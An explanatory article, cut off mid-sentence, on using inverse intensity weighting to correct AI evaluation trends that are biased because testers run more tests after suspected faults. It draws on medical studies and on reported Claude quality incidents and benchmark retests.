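# Correcting AI evaluation trends when models are tested more often after suspected problems: inverse intensity weighting

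## Why does extra testing after suspected problems distort a model's recorded trend?

Inverse intensity weighting (IIW) is a statistical method for correcting averages and trends when the frequency of measurement is related to what is being measured. Biostatisticians developed it for patient records, which contain too many bad days because patients tend to see a doctor when they feel ill. Lin, Scharfstein and Rosenheck proposed the method in *Analysis of longitudinal data with irregular, outcome-dependent follow-up* (2004).

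Records of tests on AI models can go wrong in the same way. A model may change after its release because the developer updates it or because a fault enters the software that runs it. Developers and outside testers therefore keep running evaluations, which are sets of tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. They schedule some runs in advance and add others after a complaint or a poor result, so the added runs pile up in the weeks when the model is doing badly.

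The evaluation log is the dated record of all these results, for one or more deployed models. Each entry is a test, meaning one run of an evaluation on a model at one time, which gives one score. The unit is what the log tracks over time, which may be a model, a version of it, an endpoint (the address other software uses to reach the model) or a single deployment. In the medical studies, the unit is a patient. A scheduled test is one whose date the testers fixed without regard to the model's condition. A triggered test follows a trigger, such as a complaint or a low score, that made an extra test more likely. Test intensity is the rate of testing at a particular moment, given the information available up to then.

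Most readers of a log want to know the average score over all time, including the hours when nobody was testing. The target is similar in the medical literature. Buzkova and Lumley (2005), in *Longitudinal Data Analysis for Generalized Linear Models under Irregular, Biased Sampling*, model a person's average outcome at any time, assuming that the outcome has a value even when nobody measures it. An AI model likewise has a pass rate when no test is running, and that rate affects the people using it then.

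### A model that averages 78% and a log that averages 71.25%

A hypothetical model passes 80% of the tasks in an evaluation in its normal state and 60% in a faulty state. It is faulty 10% of the time, so its true average is 0.9 × 80 + 0.1 × 60 = 78%. Testers run the evaluation once a week while the model is normal, but complaints lead them to run it every day while it is faulty.

Over 100 weeks the model is normal for 90 and faulty for 10. The normal weeks produce 90 tests and the faulty weeks produce 70. A state that took up a tenth of the time has supplied 70 of the 160 entries, or nearly 44% of the log. The log's average is

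(0.9 × 80 + 0.7 × 60) / 1.6 = 71.25%,

where 1.6 is the average number of tests a week. That is 6.75 points too low, although every entry is correct and nobody misgraded anything. The whole error comes from the dates. More testing on the same pattern does not help either: with 16,000 tests in place of 160, the log would give a more precise estimate of 71.25%.

Weighting each test by one over the test intensity at that time removes the error. A test in a normal week gets a weight of 1, and a test in a faulty week gets 1/7. The 70 tests from faulty weeks now count as 10, one for each faulty week, and the weighted average is (90 × 80 + 10 × 60) / 100 = 78%. Pullenayegum (2026), in *Analysis of longitudinal data with irregular observation times*, compares the procedure to survey weighting, in which a pollster who has reached too many pensioners gives each of them less weight. In practice the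 procedure is harder than in this example, because an analyst has to estimate the intensities.

Extra tests distort the recorded trend only when their timing is informative, meaning that test times are related to the scores, so the average logged score differs from the model's average over the whole period. If the testers ran seven tests a week around every product launch, and the model was faulty no more often in launch weeks than in other weeks, the log would still average 78%.

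Test timing can be informative even when no one suspects a problem. Farzanfar, Abumuamar and colleagues (2017), in *Longitudinal studies that use data collected as part of usual care*, give the example of older patients who have higher blood pressure and also get it measured more often, even though they didn't come in feeling ill. Similarly, if a log covers several versions of a model and the newest version has both the most tests and the best scores, the log's average will be too high.

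Problems can also lead to less testing. *Intercept Estimation of Semi‐Parametric Joint Models in the Context of Longitudinal Data* points out that unwell patients may visit a clinic more often because they are worried, or less often because they cannot get there. If testers managed only one test a fortnight while the model was faulty, perhaps because the service kept timing out, the logged scores would average about 78.9%, slightly overstating the model's performance.

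### From a wrong level to a wrong trend

Suppose the model and the testers behave the same way every quarter. The log then averages 71.25% each quarter, while the true figure is 78%. The log is too low, but both trends are flat, so a reader who only wants to know whether the model is getting worse would draw the right conclusion from the raw log. This holds only while the model's behavior and the testers' responses stay the same.

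A little algebra makes the condition clearer. Write *p* for the share of time the model is faulty and *r* for the number of tests in a faulty week per test in a normal week. Faulty periods then supply this share of the log:

*pr* / (1 − *p* + *pr*)

The log's average falls short of the true average by the gap between the two states' scores (20 points here) multiplied by

*p*(1 − *p*)(*r* − 1) / (1 + *p*(*r* − 1)).

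With *p* = 0.1 and *r* = 7, the second expression is 0.3375, which gives the 6.75 points. The shortfall depends on how often the model is faulty, how strongly testers react and how bad the faults are. If any of these changes over time, the shortfall usually changes too, and that change becomes part of the model's trend in the raw log.

In the first case, only the testers' behavior changes. The model remains faulty 10% of the time, but over four quarters the team goes from one test a week in faulty periods to three, then five, then seven. An embarrassing incident or cheaper automated runs might cause this.

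| Quarter | Tests a week when faulty | Faulty periods' share of the log | True average | Log's average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 10% | 78% | 78% |
| 2 | 3 | 25% | 78% | 75% |
| 3 | 5 | 36% | 78% | 72.9% |
| 4 | 7 | 44% | 78% | 71.3% |

A straight line fitted to the last column falls by about 2.2 points a quarter. A plot of it would suggest that the model was steadily declining, although only the team's testing rates changed. The first quarter's figure is accurate only because the team was then testing at the same rate in both states.

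The log can also exaggerate a real decline. If testers keep running seven tests a week in faulty periods while the model's faulty time rises from 10% to 20%, the true average falls two points, from 78% to 76%. The log's average falls about four points, from 71.3% to 67.3%.

How much the log exaggerates a decline depends on the starting point, so halving the logged decline does not always correct it. If faulty time goes from 40% to 50%, the true average again falls by two points, from 72% to 70%, but the log's average falls by only one, from 63.5% to 62.5%. At 40%, faulty weeks already supply more than four fifths of the log's entries, so their share has little room to grow. With a seven-to-one ratio, the log overstates a small further deterioration when faulty time is below about 27% and understates it when faulty time is above that level.

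Extra testing also makes the log's average respond too strongly to score changes in faulty periods and too weakly to changes in normal periods, which make up most of the time. In the original example, if the faults become more severe and the model's pass rate during them falls from 60% to 50%, the true average falls by 1 point but the log's average falls by 4.4. If the developer instead raises the normal pass rate from 80% to 85%, the true average rises by 4.5 points but the log's average rises by only 2.8.

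These effects can combine to reverse a trend. If a developer cuts the faulty time from 10% to 5% while the testers increase their testing in faulty periods from three to seven tests a week, the true average rises from 78% to 79%, but the log's average falls from 75% to 74.6%.

A common repair is to average within each period first, so that a busy quarter counts no more than a quiet one. Farzanfar and colleagues considered the medical version, which takes one mean per patient per year. This gives every patient equal representation, but sick days are still overrepresented within each year, so the yearly mean still overstates the burden of disease. Quarterly means of an evaluation log, such as those in the table above, have the same defect. Weekly means would work in the running example, but only because every week has at least one test and the model never changes state mid-week.

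### Patients who visit when unwell

Medicine met this problem first because much of its long-run data comes from ordinary care, where no study protocol fixes the visit dates. Sicker patients are seen more often for more than one reason. *Why recommended visit intervals should be extracted when conducting longitudinal analyses* (Garrett, Patel and colleagues, 2024) uses data from 2,912 visits to a Toronto hospital by 149 children with juvenile dermatomyositis, a rare autoimmune disease that causes rashes and muscle weakness. Physicians typically ask sicker patients to come back sooner, and families also come in before the agreed date when the disease flares. An AI team that decides to test twice as often after a bad month is like the physician, and a tester who runs an evaluation because the model seemed odd that morning is like the family.

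Laboratory tests show the pattern too. *Routine laboratory trajectories predict organ-level complications in cancer* lists tests ordered on clinical suspicion and more frequent testing in severe disease among the sources of bias in hospital data. Rusanov, Weiskopf and colleagues (2014), in *Hidden in plain sight*, measured the second of these in the records of 10,000 patients who had received anaesthetic services. Patients in Class 4 of the American Society of Anesthesiologists' physical status scale, on which a higher class means worse health, had 5.05 times as many days with laboratory results as patients in Class 1. By comparison, the seven-to-one ratio in the running example looks steep but not absurd, though Rusanov and colleagues compared sick people with healthy people, while the example compares one model's bad weeks with its good ones.

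Buzkova and Lumley use asthma to explain why extra measurements during bad periods distort estimated relationships as well as averages. Suppose researchers want to know how air pollution affects lung function in the general public. People having an asthma attack seek medical help more often and have lower lung function, so attack days make up most of the data. The resulting estimate is fair for clinic visitors, most of whom were having an attack, but exaggerates the effect for everyone else. A model's trend can be distorted in the same way because it is also a relationship, between time and the model's scores.

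The best-known measurement of this distortion comes from Buzkova, Brown and John-Stewart's (2010) study of HIV-positive mothers. The women had scheduled visits but were also more likely to come in between them when they were unwell. Pullenayegum reports that an analysis ignoring this overestimated the prevalence of pneumonia two-fold. That figure is relative to a corrected estimate, because nobody monitored the women continuously to establish the true prevalence.

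When a condition is rare, its share of the record is roughly its true share multiplied by the ratio of visit rates. In the two-state arithmetic above, women who came only about twice as often when ill would therefore produce a doubling. The distortion is larger in the running example, where a fault present 10% of the time makes up 44% of the log. Anyone who used that log to estimate how often the model was faulty, rather than how well it scored, would overestimate by a factor of more than four.

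Medical researchers have mostly not checked for this. Farzanfar and colleagues searched the databases MEDLINE and EMBASE for studies published between January 2005 and May 2015 that followed patients through their usual care and measured an outcome at least three times. They left out studies whose protocol set the visit times. They found 1,546 articles, read 279 in full, and included 44.

Of those 44 studies, 25 reported how many visits each patient made and three described the gaps between visits. Ten gave no summary of visit numbers, gaps or length of follow-up. Forty-one did not examine what predicted the timing of visits. For 38 of them, or 86%, the reviewers could not tell from the published information whether informative timing was a problem. It was a problem in all of the other six, and only one of those, a study of weight trajectories in 11,735 severely obese patients, used a method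 designed for it, inverse intensity weighting.

All six studies that reported enough detail to check had the problem, but they may not be typical of the other 38. Farzanfar and colleagues say that poor reporting prevents a definite answer, but they suspect that many of the 44 needed a correction, because standard analyses avoid the bias only under narrow conditions. Generalized estimating equations, a common way of fitting averages to repeated measurements, require visit times to be independent of past and future outcomes. Mixed models, which 20 of the studies used, give unbiased estimates under informative timing only if they include whatever predicts the visits, and hardly any of the researchers had looked for those predictors.

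## How have tests of deployed models followed suspected problems in practice?

The evidence on how people test deployed AI models is more limited than the medical evidence on clinic visits. It consists mostly of episodes in which users complained, someone ran more tests and the results became public. Four episodes from 2025 and 2026 involve Claude, Anthropic's family of AI models. In three of them, people ran tests because they suspected a problem, but the timing of the tests explains little of the reported declines. Some declines came from real faults, and others from a change in the tasks or from a different model answering them.

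### No agreed schedule

Developers have no standard for how often to test a model after release. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), published by the US standards agency NIST as AI 800-4, drew on 87 papers and on three workshops with more than 250 participants. It calls best practices and validated methods for monitoring deployed systems "nascent". Workshop participants asked how often to monitor a system, whether events or the calendar should set the schedule, and how to follow a system over the long term instead of from one incident to the next. They also wanted agreed baselines, with thresholds for how far a score may drift before someone reviews it. The report does not list the bias that event-driven testing puts into a trend as an open problem, although a threshold that triggers extra tests would contribute to it.

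The European Union's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI goes further, but the European Commission describes its *Safety & Security Chapter* as relevant only to the small number of providers of the most advanced models. Under the chapter, a signatory must carry out a full risk assessment, including model evaluations, before it releases a model. It must do so again whenever it has reasonable grounds to believe that something, such as a serious incident or near miss, has materially undermined its case for the model's safety.

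The code does require more assessment after some incidents, but the company may reuse any part of its earlier assessment that still holds, so it does not always have to rerun every evaluation. The incidents that companies have to report are also serious ones, such as deaths, major cybersecurity breaches or disruption of critical infrastructure. A bug that makes a model worse at programming would probably not count.

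Signatories also commit to lighter evaluations at "trigger points", which they define in advance using measures such as elapsed time or training compute. A test at a trigger point set by the calendar is a scheduled test. For its most capable models, a company must also update its report to regulators at least every six months, unless the model's capabilities, tendencies and access to tools haven't changed. This exemption removes entries from stable periods, so a log that met only the code's minimum requirements would overrepresent periods of change and trouble. There is little practice to examine yet, since the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* gives August 2, 2026 as the start of enforcement.

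### How far dates alone can move an average

The formula for a log's shortfall puts a ceiling on the effect of timing. For a given testing ratio *r*, the shortfall is largest when the model is faulty for a share 1/(1 + √*r*) of the time. It then equals the gap between the model's normal and faulty scores multiplied by

(√*r* − 1) / (√*r* + 1).

For *r* = 7, as in the running example, this is about 0.45, so the log can understate the average by at most 45% of the gap. That is 9 points if faults lower the score by 20 points, and less than 1.5 points if they lower it by 3. The shortfall in any quarter is between zero and this maximum, so if the gap stays the same, a change in testing habits within that range can't create a false decline larger than the maximum between any two quarters.

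### August to September 2025: three bugs behind the complaints

In early August 2025, users began reporting worse answers from Claude. According to Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues*, the company's engineers could not at first distinguish these reports from the usual variation in feedback. The reports kept coming, and in late August the company opened an investigation, which found three bugs in the infrastructure that runs the models.

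The best-documented bug was a routing error. Starting on August 5, it sent about 0.8% of requests for the model Claude Sonnet 4 to servers configured for much longer inputs. On August 29, a routine change in how Anthropic spread traffic across its servers made the error more common, and in the worst hour, on August 31, it affected 16% of Sonnet 4 requests. About 30% of the people using Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, had at least one message go to the wrong type of server. Software changes in the last week of August introduced two more bugs. One occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into answers to English questions, and the other sometimes made the system discard the most likely next word.

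Anthropic's regular evaluations at the time did not capture the problems users were describing. Anthropic attributes this partly to noise in the evaluations and partly to Claude's ability to recover from isolated mistakes and still pass the task.

The effect on pass rates may have been very small. Suppose a misrouted request lowers the chance of passing by 20 points, the same gap as in the running example. With 0.8% of requests affected, the average pass rate would fall from 80% to 79.84%. A 500-task evaluation has a standard error of about 1.8 points at that level, so it would not reveal the drop. If testers drew fresh tasks each time, they would need about half a million tasks per run for the difference between two runs to reach two standard errors. In the worst hour, the pass rate would fall by 3.2 points, which a pair of 500-task runs could still easily miss.

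Where the tests ran also mattered. After the investigation, Anthropic promised to run evaluations continuously on its "true production systems", which suggests that at least some of the earlier ones ran elsewhere. An evaluation whose requests never reach the faulty servers won't detect the fault, however often it runs. The word-discarding bug could also let a prompt work on one request and fail on the next, so a single run of each task could miss it by chance.

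Anthropic's account contains no evaluation scores, but the order of events suggests roughly what an evaluation log would look like. It would have routine entries with no visible change through most of August, then a cluster of extra runs from the end of the month. A reader of the log would probably date the decline to the start of the investigation, about three weeks after the routing error began.

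The extra runs would also lower the log's average, but with a gap of 3.2 points and seven-to-one testing, they would lower it by at most about 1.4 points, which is less than the standard error of one 500-task run. A bigger worry is that engineers hunting for a bug choose prompts that are likely to trigger it, so the failure rate in those runs is a poor guide to ordinary use. Anthropic also built new evaluations that are better at distinguishing working systems from broken ones, and scores from these can't simply continue the old series.

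### March to April 2026: evaluations that did not reproduce the complaints

Users complained again in the spring of 2026, this time about Claude Code. *Anthropic says engineering missteps were behind Claude Code's monthlong decline* (Nolan, 2026) describes weeks of backlash during which Anthropic at first implied that nothing was wrong. Anthropic eventually traced the problem to three product changes, which it dates in *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*.

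| In force (2026) | Change | Result |
|---|---|---|
| March 4 to April 7 | Lower default setting for how long the model reasons | Less thorough answers |
| March 26 to April 10 | Faulty feature for clearing old reasoning from idle sessions | Forgetful, repetitive behavior |
| April 16 to April 20 | Instruction to keep responses short | Worse coding |

Anthropic began looking into the reports in early March, but at first neither its evaluations nor its employees' own use of the product reproduced the problems. One likely reason is that the forgetfulness bug appeared only after a session had been idle for more than an hour, which would seldom happen in an automated evaluation. An unrelated change to the display also hid the bug in most command-line sessions.

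None of the changes affected the API, the interface through which outside software calls the model. A tester who ran evaluations through the API could have recorded steady scores for the whole 47 days from March 4 to April 20. Those scores would have been accurate for the API but misleading about Claude Code. Testing the API more often, or weighting the results, would not have helped, because the evaluations did not test Claude Code.

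Anthropic had tested the instruction to keep responses short internally for several weeks, and no evaluation had shown a decline. During the investigation, it removed individual lines from the model's standing instructions to see what each one did, and ran a broader set of evaluations. One evaluation showed a 3% drop for both Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.7. Anthropic withdrew the instruction in response, which also changed what later tests would find.

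Timing can't explain that 3% drop, because the engineers compared two sets of instructions, not two dates. Selection is a bigger concern. If a team runs many evaluations and singles out the one that moved, chance alone may have produced a drop that small. The same drop in two models makes chance less likely, but Anthropic does not say how many evaluations it ran or how often it repeated them.

The result could still mislead someone reading a log. The evaluation that found the drop was not in the earlier suite, so it may have had no entries from before the investigation. If an analyst averaged all the evaluations run each week, adding this one would shift the average just because its tasks were easier or harder than the rest. Unlike doctors, who can't go back and take last month's blood pressure, developers can restore an old configuration and run the new evaluation on it.

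Complaints were also an imperfect guide to when the product was faulty. By Anthropic's dates, none of the three changes was in effect between April 10 and April 16. Axios' *Anthropic's AI downgrade stings power users* (2026) reported another theory, that users had got used to something that once felt magical and were noticing its flaws more. A participant in the workshops that Rao and colleagues describe similarly said that people tend to ignore automatic requests for feedback unless they are unhappy.

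False alarms make the average of a raw log more accurate. Suppose the testers in the running example also tested daily during ten normal weeks because of groundless complaints. Their log would hold 220 tests and average 73.6%, which is closer to the truth than the original 71.25%.

### April 2026: a retest with five times as many tasks

During this dispute, BridgeMind, the team behind a coding benchmark called BridgeBench, retested Claude Opus 4.6 for hallucination, or making things up. Okoth (2026), in *Viral BridgeBench Post Claims Claude Opus 4.6 Was ‘Nerfed’*, quotes BridgeMind's announcement that the model's accuracy had fallen from 83.3% to 68.3%, moving it from second place to tenth. BridgeMind presented this as proof that Anthropic had weakened the model.

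Paul Calcraft, a computer scientist, pointed out that the earlier score came from six tasks and the later one from 30. On the six tasks in both runs, the score fell only from 87.6% to 85.4%. VentureBeat treated this as the most important rebuttal and quoted him calling the retest a "DIFFERENT BENCHMARK".

The earlier run's published score is 83.3% in one place and 87.6% in another, which is odd if the run consisted of only those six tasks. BridgeBench may calculate more than one kind of score, but Okoth doesn't explain the difference. If the two figures for the later run are on the same scale, the 24 new tasks averaged about 64%, against 85.4% for the original six, so the new tasks were much harder for this model and account for most of the fall.

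Chance could explain much of the rest of the decline. With six tasks and a score of 83.3%, the standard error could be as large as 15 points, the size of the whole reported decline. On the shared tasks, a 2.2-point change in the average is equivalent to a 13-point change on one task. Calcraft attributed most of that change to one fabrication in a run that BridgeMind had not repeated.

Inverse intensity weighting would have done nothing for this comparison. A straight line through two points is the same whatever weight each point gets.

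The retest probably took place in the few days when none of the known faults was active. *Claude Opus 4.6 accuracy on BridgeBench hallucination test drops* (bratao, 2026), an online forum submission, linked on April 12 to a post in which BridgeMind described the retest as having happened that day. By then Anthropic had restored the longer reasoning setting and fixed the forgetfulness bug, but had not yet added the instruction to keep responses short.

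Delays like this reduce the distortion in a raw log. Suppose the testers in the running example noticed each fault only halfway through, then kept testing daily after the repair for as long as they had before it. They would still run 160 tests, but 120 would come from normal periods and the log would average 75%. The log would also contain stretches of normal scores from weeks when the testers thought the model was broken.

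BridgeMind's suspicion had some basis, though its retest was poor evidence. Users of Claude Code had just spent a month with the shorter reasoning setting. Okoth also mentions an independent analysis of more than 6,800 Claude Code sessions, in which the model's reasoning depth had dropped by roughly 67% by late February, before any of the three changes Anthropic listed. A feature that let the model adjust its own reasoning may explain the drop, but the published accounts don't settle it.

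### July 2026: a score that belonged partly to another model

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, withdrew it, and brought it back in July. When BridgeMind retested it, its debugging score fell from 86.2 to 25.9, mainly because a safety classifier, a program that screens requests before they reach the model, had diverted most of the debugging tasks to another model.

Mercor, a company with its own benchmarks, saw a smaller drop of the same kind. Mercor's *Fable 5 is back. Here's what changed* attributes it to a new cybersecurity classifier that flagged harmless coding and debugging requests more often and passed them to Claude Opus 4.8. On Mercor's software engineering benchmark, the returned model passed 54.8% of tasks on the first attempt, down about 10 points from June. Nearly all of the loss came from tasks that involve diagnosing faults from the data a running program produces,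 where the pass rate fell from 69.67% to 50.33%, while the rate on integration tasks fell by only two points. On a separate benchmark of professional-services work, the score went from 43.6% to 43.3%, well within the margin of error. A classifier that reacts to certain kinds of request would produce this pattern, unlike a general decline in the model.

The size of such a drop depends heavily on how the tester scores a diverted task. Fable 5 already had classifiers in June, and *Claude’s Benchmark Problems* compares how testers dealt with them. The testing company Vals AI published results under two scoring rules. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, Fable 5 scored 93.18% when Opus 4.8 was allowed to answer the blocked questions and 55.56% when each blocked question counted as a failure. The model, questions and date were the same, so the difference of nearly 38 points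 came from the scoring rule.

A similar rule could produce BridgeMind's figure. If Fable 5 had kept its June score on 30% of the tasks and scored zero on the other 70%, its overall score would have been 25.9. The match doesn't establish how BridgeMind treated the diverted tasks, and Opus 4.8 may instead have done badly on them.

Two testers could also send the same prompt on the same afternoon and log different results if one used Claude Code and the other used the API. In Claude Code, Opus 4.8 took over a flagged request automatically, and a separate log event recorded the switch. Through the API, the tester got a refusal and could choose whether to retry the request on Opus 4.8.

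The model's return was an obvious occasion for a retest, whether or not anyone had complained, and the timing of the retest explains none of the drop between the two scores. Whether the drop was real depends on what the log is supposed to measure. A programmer who used Fable 5 for debugging in July did get less help from it, but a score based largely on Opus 4.8's answers, or on refusals, is very little evidence of whether the underlying model had deteriorated. Anthropic can also retune its classifiers at any time, so even the logged scores of the public product may shift without a new model.

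### Errors that weights leave in place

Weighting changes how much each logged score counts but not the score itself, so the correction works only if scores from different times measure the same thing.

Suppose the model in the running example stays the same between two quarters, but the testers switch to tasks that are 10 points harder whether or not the model is faulty. The log's raw average falls from 71.25% to 61.25%, and its weighted average falls from 78% to 68%. Weighting removes the 6.75-point error from each quarter but does not remove the false 10-point decline.

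This problem is harder to spot if only the triggered tests change. Suppose routine runs keep the old tasks, while the daily runs in faulty weeks use the harder ones, as might happen when investigators bring in a broader suite. Scores in faulty weeks then average 50% instead of 60%. The raw average is 66.9%, and the weighted average is 77%, only one point below the true value. But anyone who used the log to estimate the severity of the faults would conclude that they lowered scores by 30 points rather than 20.

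The right correction depends on what changed. If the tasks differ, an analyst can limit the comparison to the shared ones, as Calcraft did, or run the new tasks on an old configuration. If a classifier diverts requests, the analyst needs to know which model answered and decide whether to track the product or the model. If the grader or scoring rule is new, the analyst has to grade the old answers again, which is possible only if someone kept them. If there are too few tasks or repeats, the analyst needs more of both. Weighting usually makes this last problem slightly worse, because the estimate then depends more on some tests than on others.

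These repairs need to come before any weighting, because a bad measurement can also affect when tests are run. If a harder set of tasks produces a low score, and the team responds to low scores by testing every day, the log will contain a burst of triggered tests from a time when nothing was wrong with the model.

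## How does inverse intensity weighting work?

Once the scores in a log are comparable, an analyst can correct for the uneven timing of the tests. The running example supplied the testing rates, so this took one line of arithmetic. A real log contains only the test dates and whatever else the team recorded, so the analyst has to estimate the rates from those.

In the method from *Analysis of longitudinal data with irregular, outcome-dependent follow-up*, the analyst first fits a model of when tests happen, which gives each test a weight, and then fits a trend to the weighted scores. The method builds on work by the statisticians Robins, Rotnitzky and Zhao. Buzkova and Lumley simplified the weights, and IrregLong, a package for the statistical programming language R, uses their version.

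Estimating the rates usually takes many units, so suppose the running example now involves a company with a fleet of 100 deployments of the model, of which 90 are normal and 10 are faulty at any moment. Testers test each normal deployment once a week and each faulty one seven times a week. A week's log then has 90 tests of normal deployments and 70 of faulty ones, and its average is again 71.25%, while the true average is 78%. Suppose the log also records complaints, and a deployment has an open complaint exactly when it is faulty.

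### A model of when tests happen

For each unit, let *N*(*t*) be the number of tests up to time *t*. Statisticians call *N*(*t*) a counting process. Its increase at time *t*, written d*N*(*t*), is 1 if a test happens then and 0 otherwise.

In symbols, the test intensity is

λ(*t* | past) = (probability of a test between *t* and *t* + ε, given the recorded past) / ε, for a very small ε.

The recorded past includes everything logged before *t*, such as earlier test dates, scores and complaints. A deployment with an open complaint has an intensity of seven tests a week, so the chance that it is tested in the next hour is about 7/168, or 4.2%. Without a complaint, the chance is 0.6%.

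No log is long enough to give a separate estimate for every possible past. Analysts therefore usually assume that the intensity has the form

λ(*t* | past) = λ₀(*t*) exp(γ′*Z*(*t*)).

Here *Z*(*t*) is a list of recorded facts that might make a test more or less likely, such as the last score, the number of open complaints and the number of tests so far. The list γ has one coefficient for each fact, and γ′*Z*(*t*) is the sum of the facts, each multiplied by its coefficient. The baseline λ₀(*t*) is the testing rate for a unit whose facts are all zero. It can vary over time in any way, so it accounts for changes that affect the whole fleet, such as a bigger testing budget.

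In the example, *Z*(*t*) has a single entry, which is 1 when a complaint is open and 0 otherwise. The baseline is one test a week, and exp(γ) is 7, so γ is about 1.95.

### Estimating γ from many units

The analyst estimates γ by comparing units at the same moment. Each time a test happens, one deployment out of the whole fleet is the one tested. If deployments with complaints turn up among the tested ones more often than their numbers would predict, then complaints raise the rate of testing. The estimate of γ is the value that solves

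sum over all tests of {*Z* of the tested unit − expected *Z* at that moment} = 0,

where the expected *Z* is an average over every unit in service at that moment, with each unit counted in proportion to exp(γ′*Z*). This is the equation behind Cox regression, a standard method for survival data. The baseline drops out of it because all the units share the same λ₀(*t*) at any one time.

In the fleet, 70 of each week's 160 tests are run on deployments with complaints. For any γ, the expected share of tests on these deployments is 10 exp(γ) / (90 + 10 exp(γ)), which equals the observed share when exp(γ) = 7. With only one deployment, there are no others to compare it with at the same moment, so the estimate requires further assumptions about the baseline.

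The intensity model needs data on the time without tests as well as on the tests themselves. Pullenayegum describes a patient followed for two years whose last visit came at a year and a half. Without a row for the final six months, the analysis ignores the fact that no visit happened then. Her worked example uses 154 blood samples from 59 premature babies who received phenobarbital, a drug that prevents seizures. The intensity model has 213 rows, one for each sample and one for each baby's untested time after the last sample.

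The fit should also include units with no tests, which are easy to omit because a log of results has no entries for them. In *Omitting patients with no follow-up leads to bias*, Zhang, Heath and colleagues (2025) traced how this omission causes bias. A unit with no tests adds nothing to the weighted trend equation, so dropping it affects the trend only through the estimate of γ. Suppose tests in the fleet happen at random moments and the log covers a single week. About 37% of the normal deployments would have no test that week, against 0.1% of the faulty ones. If the analyst drops the untested deployments, the remaining normal ones appear to get 1.6 tests a week, the estimated ratio falls from 7 to about 4.4, and the weighted average is 77% instead of 78%. Over a longer period, fewer deployments would go untested and the error would shrink.

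The model also assumes that the effect of a complaint is constant over time. This assumption fails in the earlier four-quarter example, where testers increased their weekly tests in faulty periods from one to seven. A single γ for the whole year would set the ratio at 4, the average of the four quarters, and the weighted quarterly averages would be 79.5%, 78.5%, 77.6% and 76.7%. The false decline would shrink from 2.2 points a quarter to 0.9. To remove it completely, the analyst has to let the ratio differ between quarters.

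To detect this problem, Buzkova and Lumley suggest plotting the differences in the equation for γ against time, with a smooth curve through them. If the effect of complaints is constant, the curve stays near zero. In the four-quarter example, it would climb from −0.21 in the first quarter to 0.13 in the last.

### The trend and its weighted equation

The trend model describes the average score at each time:

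E[*Y*(*t*)] = *X*(*t*)′β.

*Y*(*t*) is the score that a test would give at time *t*, and E means the average over all units. For a straight line, *X*(*t*) is the pair (1, *t*), and β contains the starting level and the slope. If the analyst wants only an overall average, *X*(*t*) is 1. If each score is either pass or fail, a curve that stays between 0% and 100% may fit better than a line, and Buzkova and Lumley's version allows such a curve.

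Without weights, the analyst would choose β so that

sum over all tests of *X*(*t*){*Y*(*t*) − *X*(*t*)′β} = 0.

The part in braces is the gap between a score and the trend. Solving this equation is the same as fitting a line by ordinary least squares. Inverse intensity weighting divides each term by the test intensity at that moment:

sum over all tests of *X*(*t*){*Y*(*t*) − *X*(*t*)′β} / λ(*t* | past) = 0.

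For the average score of the fleet, this becomes 90(80 − β) + (70/7)(60 − β) = 0, which gives β = 78.

The two models can use different information. Buzkova and Lumley advise choosing *X* to suit the scientific question and *Z* to predict as well as possible when measurements happen. Du, Shi and Mukherjee (2025) explain in *A new statistical approach for joint modeling of longitudinal outcomes* that an older method by Lin and Ying required the trend model to include everything that predicts when measurements happen, whereas the weighted method can also use past results and other facts outside the trend model.

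This freedom matters for evaluation logs. If the analyst included open complaints in the trend model, the model would estimate 80% for deployments without a complaint and 60% for those with one. Both figures are correct, but neither would change if the share of faulty deployments doubled from 10% to 20%. The trend over time would not show the fall in the overall average from 78% to 76%, which is what most readers want to know about.

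### Why the weights remove the error

The weighted equation works because its left-hand side averages zero when β has its true value. To see why, take one unit and a very short interval of length d*t*. The interval contributes

*X*(*t*){*Y*(*t*) − *X*(*t*)′β} d*N*(*t*) / λ(*t* | past),

which is zero unless a test happens. Now hold fixed the recorded past and the score *Y*(*t*) that a test would give. If testing depends only on the recorded past, then knowing *Y*(*t*) does not change the chance of a test, and the average of d*N*(*t*) is λ(*t* | past)d*t*. The two intensities cancel, leaving

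*X*(*t*){*Y*(*t*) − *X*(*t*)′β} d*t*.

The trend model defines *X*(*t*)′β as the average of *Y*(*t*), so the difference *Y*(*t*) − *X*(*t*)′β averages zero over all units. This is true in every interval, so the whole sum also averages zero.

The cancellation works only if the intensity is above zero wherever the analyst wants to know the trend and the tester isn't reacting to anything about the model's current condition that is missing from the log.

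Without the weights, each gap from the trend counts in proportion to the testing intensity. In the fleet, the 90 normal deployments contribute 90 × 1 × (80 − 78) = 180 a week, and the 10 faulty ones contribute 10 × 7 × (60 − 78) = −1,260. Dividing the total of −1,080 by the 160 weekly tests gives the error in the raw average, −6.75 points. With the weights, the contributions are 180 and −180, which sum to zero.

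Yiu and Su (2023), in *Accommodating informative visit times for analysing irregular longitudinal data*, describe the weighted data as a pseudo-population, an imaginary set of records in which the visit rate no longer depends on anyone's health. For AI evaluation, the weighted log resembles one from a fleet in which every deployment is tested at the same rate. This holds on average over many possible logs, but a single short log can still be off by chance.

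### When the baseline can be left out

The full weight is 1 / {λ₀(*t*) exp(γ′*Z*(*t*))}, which requires an estimate of the baseline λ₀(*t*) as well as γ. The baseline is awkward to estimate because the usual estimate, Breslow's, gives the accumulated rate up to each date. This estimate is a step function that jumps at each test, so the analyst has to smooth it to get a rate. Lin, Scharfstein and Rosenheck did this, and Buzkova and Lumley criticized the resulting estimator as fairly complicated.

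Their alternative rests on a feature of the derivation above. The average is zero at each moment separately, so multiplying all the terms at that moment by the same number leaves it at zero. The numerator of the weight can therefore be any function of time. If the analyst chooses λ₀(*t*), the baseline cancels and the weight is simply

exp(−γ′*Z*(*t*)).

The weight is 1 for a deployment without a complaint and 1/7 for one with a complaint, regardless of the baseline intensity. Standard Cox regression software provides all the estimates needed to calculate it.

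This shortcut depends on the trend model being right. If the true trend is curved and the analyst fits a straight line, the average gap from the line is positive at some dates and negative at others. The fitted line then depends on how much weight each date gets. The shorter weights make each date count in proportion to λ₀(*t*), which pulls the line closer to the true trend at the dates with the most testing.

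Suppose the fleet's true average is 80% in the first quarter, 76% in the second and 74% in the third and fourth. Suppose also that the testing budget varies during the year for reasons unrelated to faults, so that every deployment, healthy or not, gets ten times as many tests in some quarters as in others. A straight line through the quarterly averages then has these slopes, in points per quarter:

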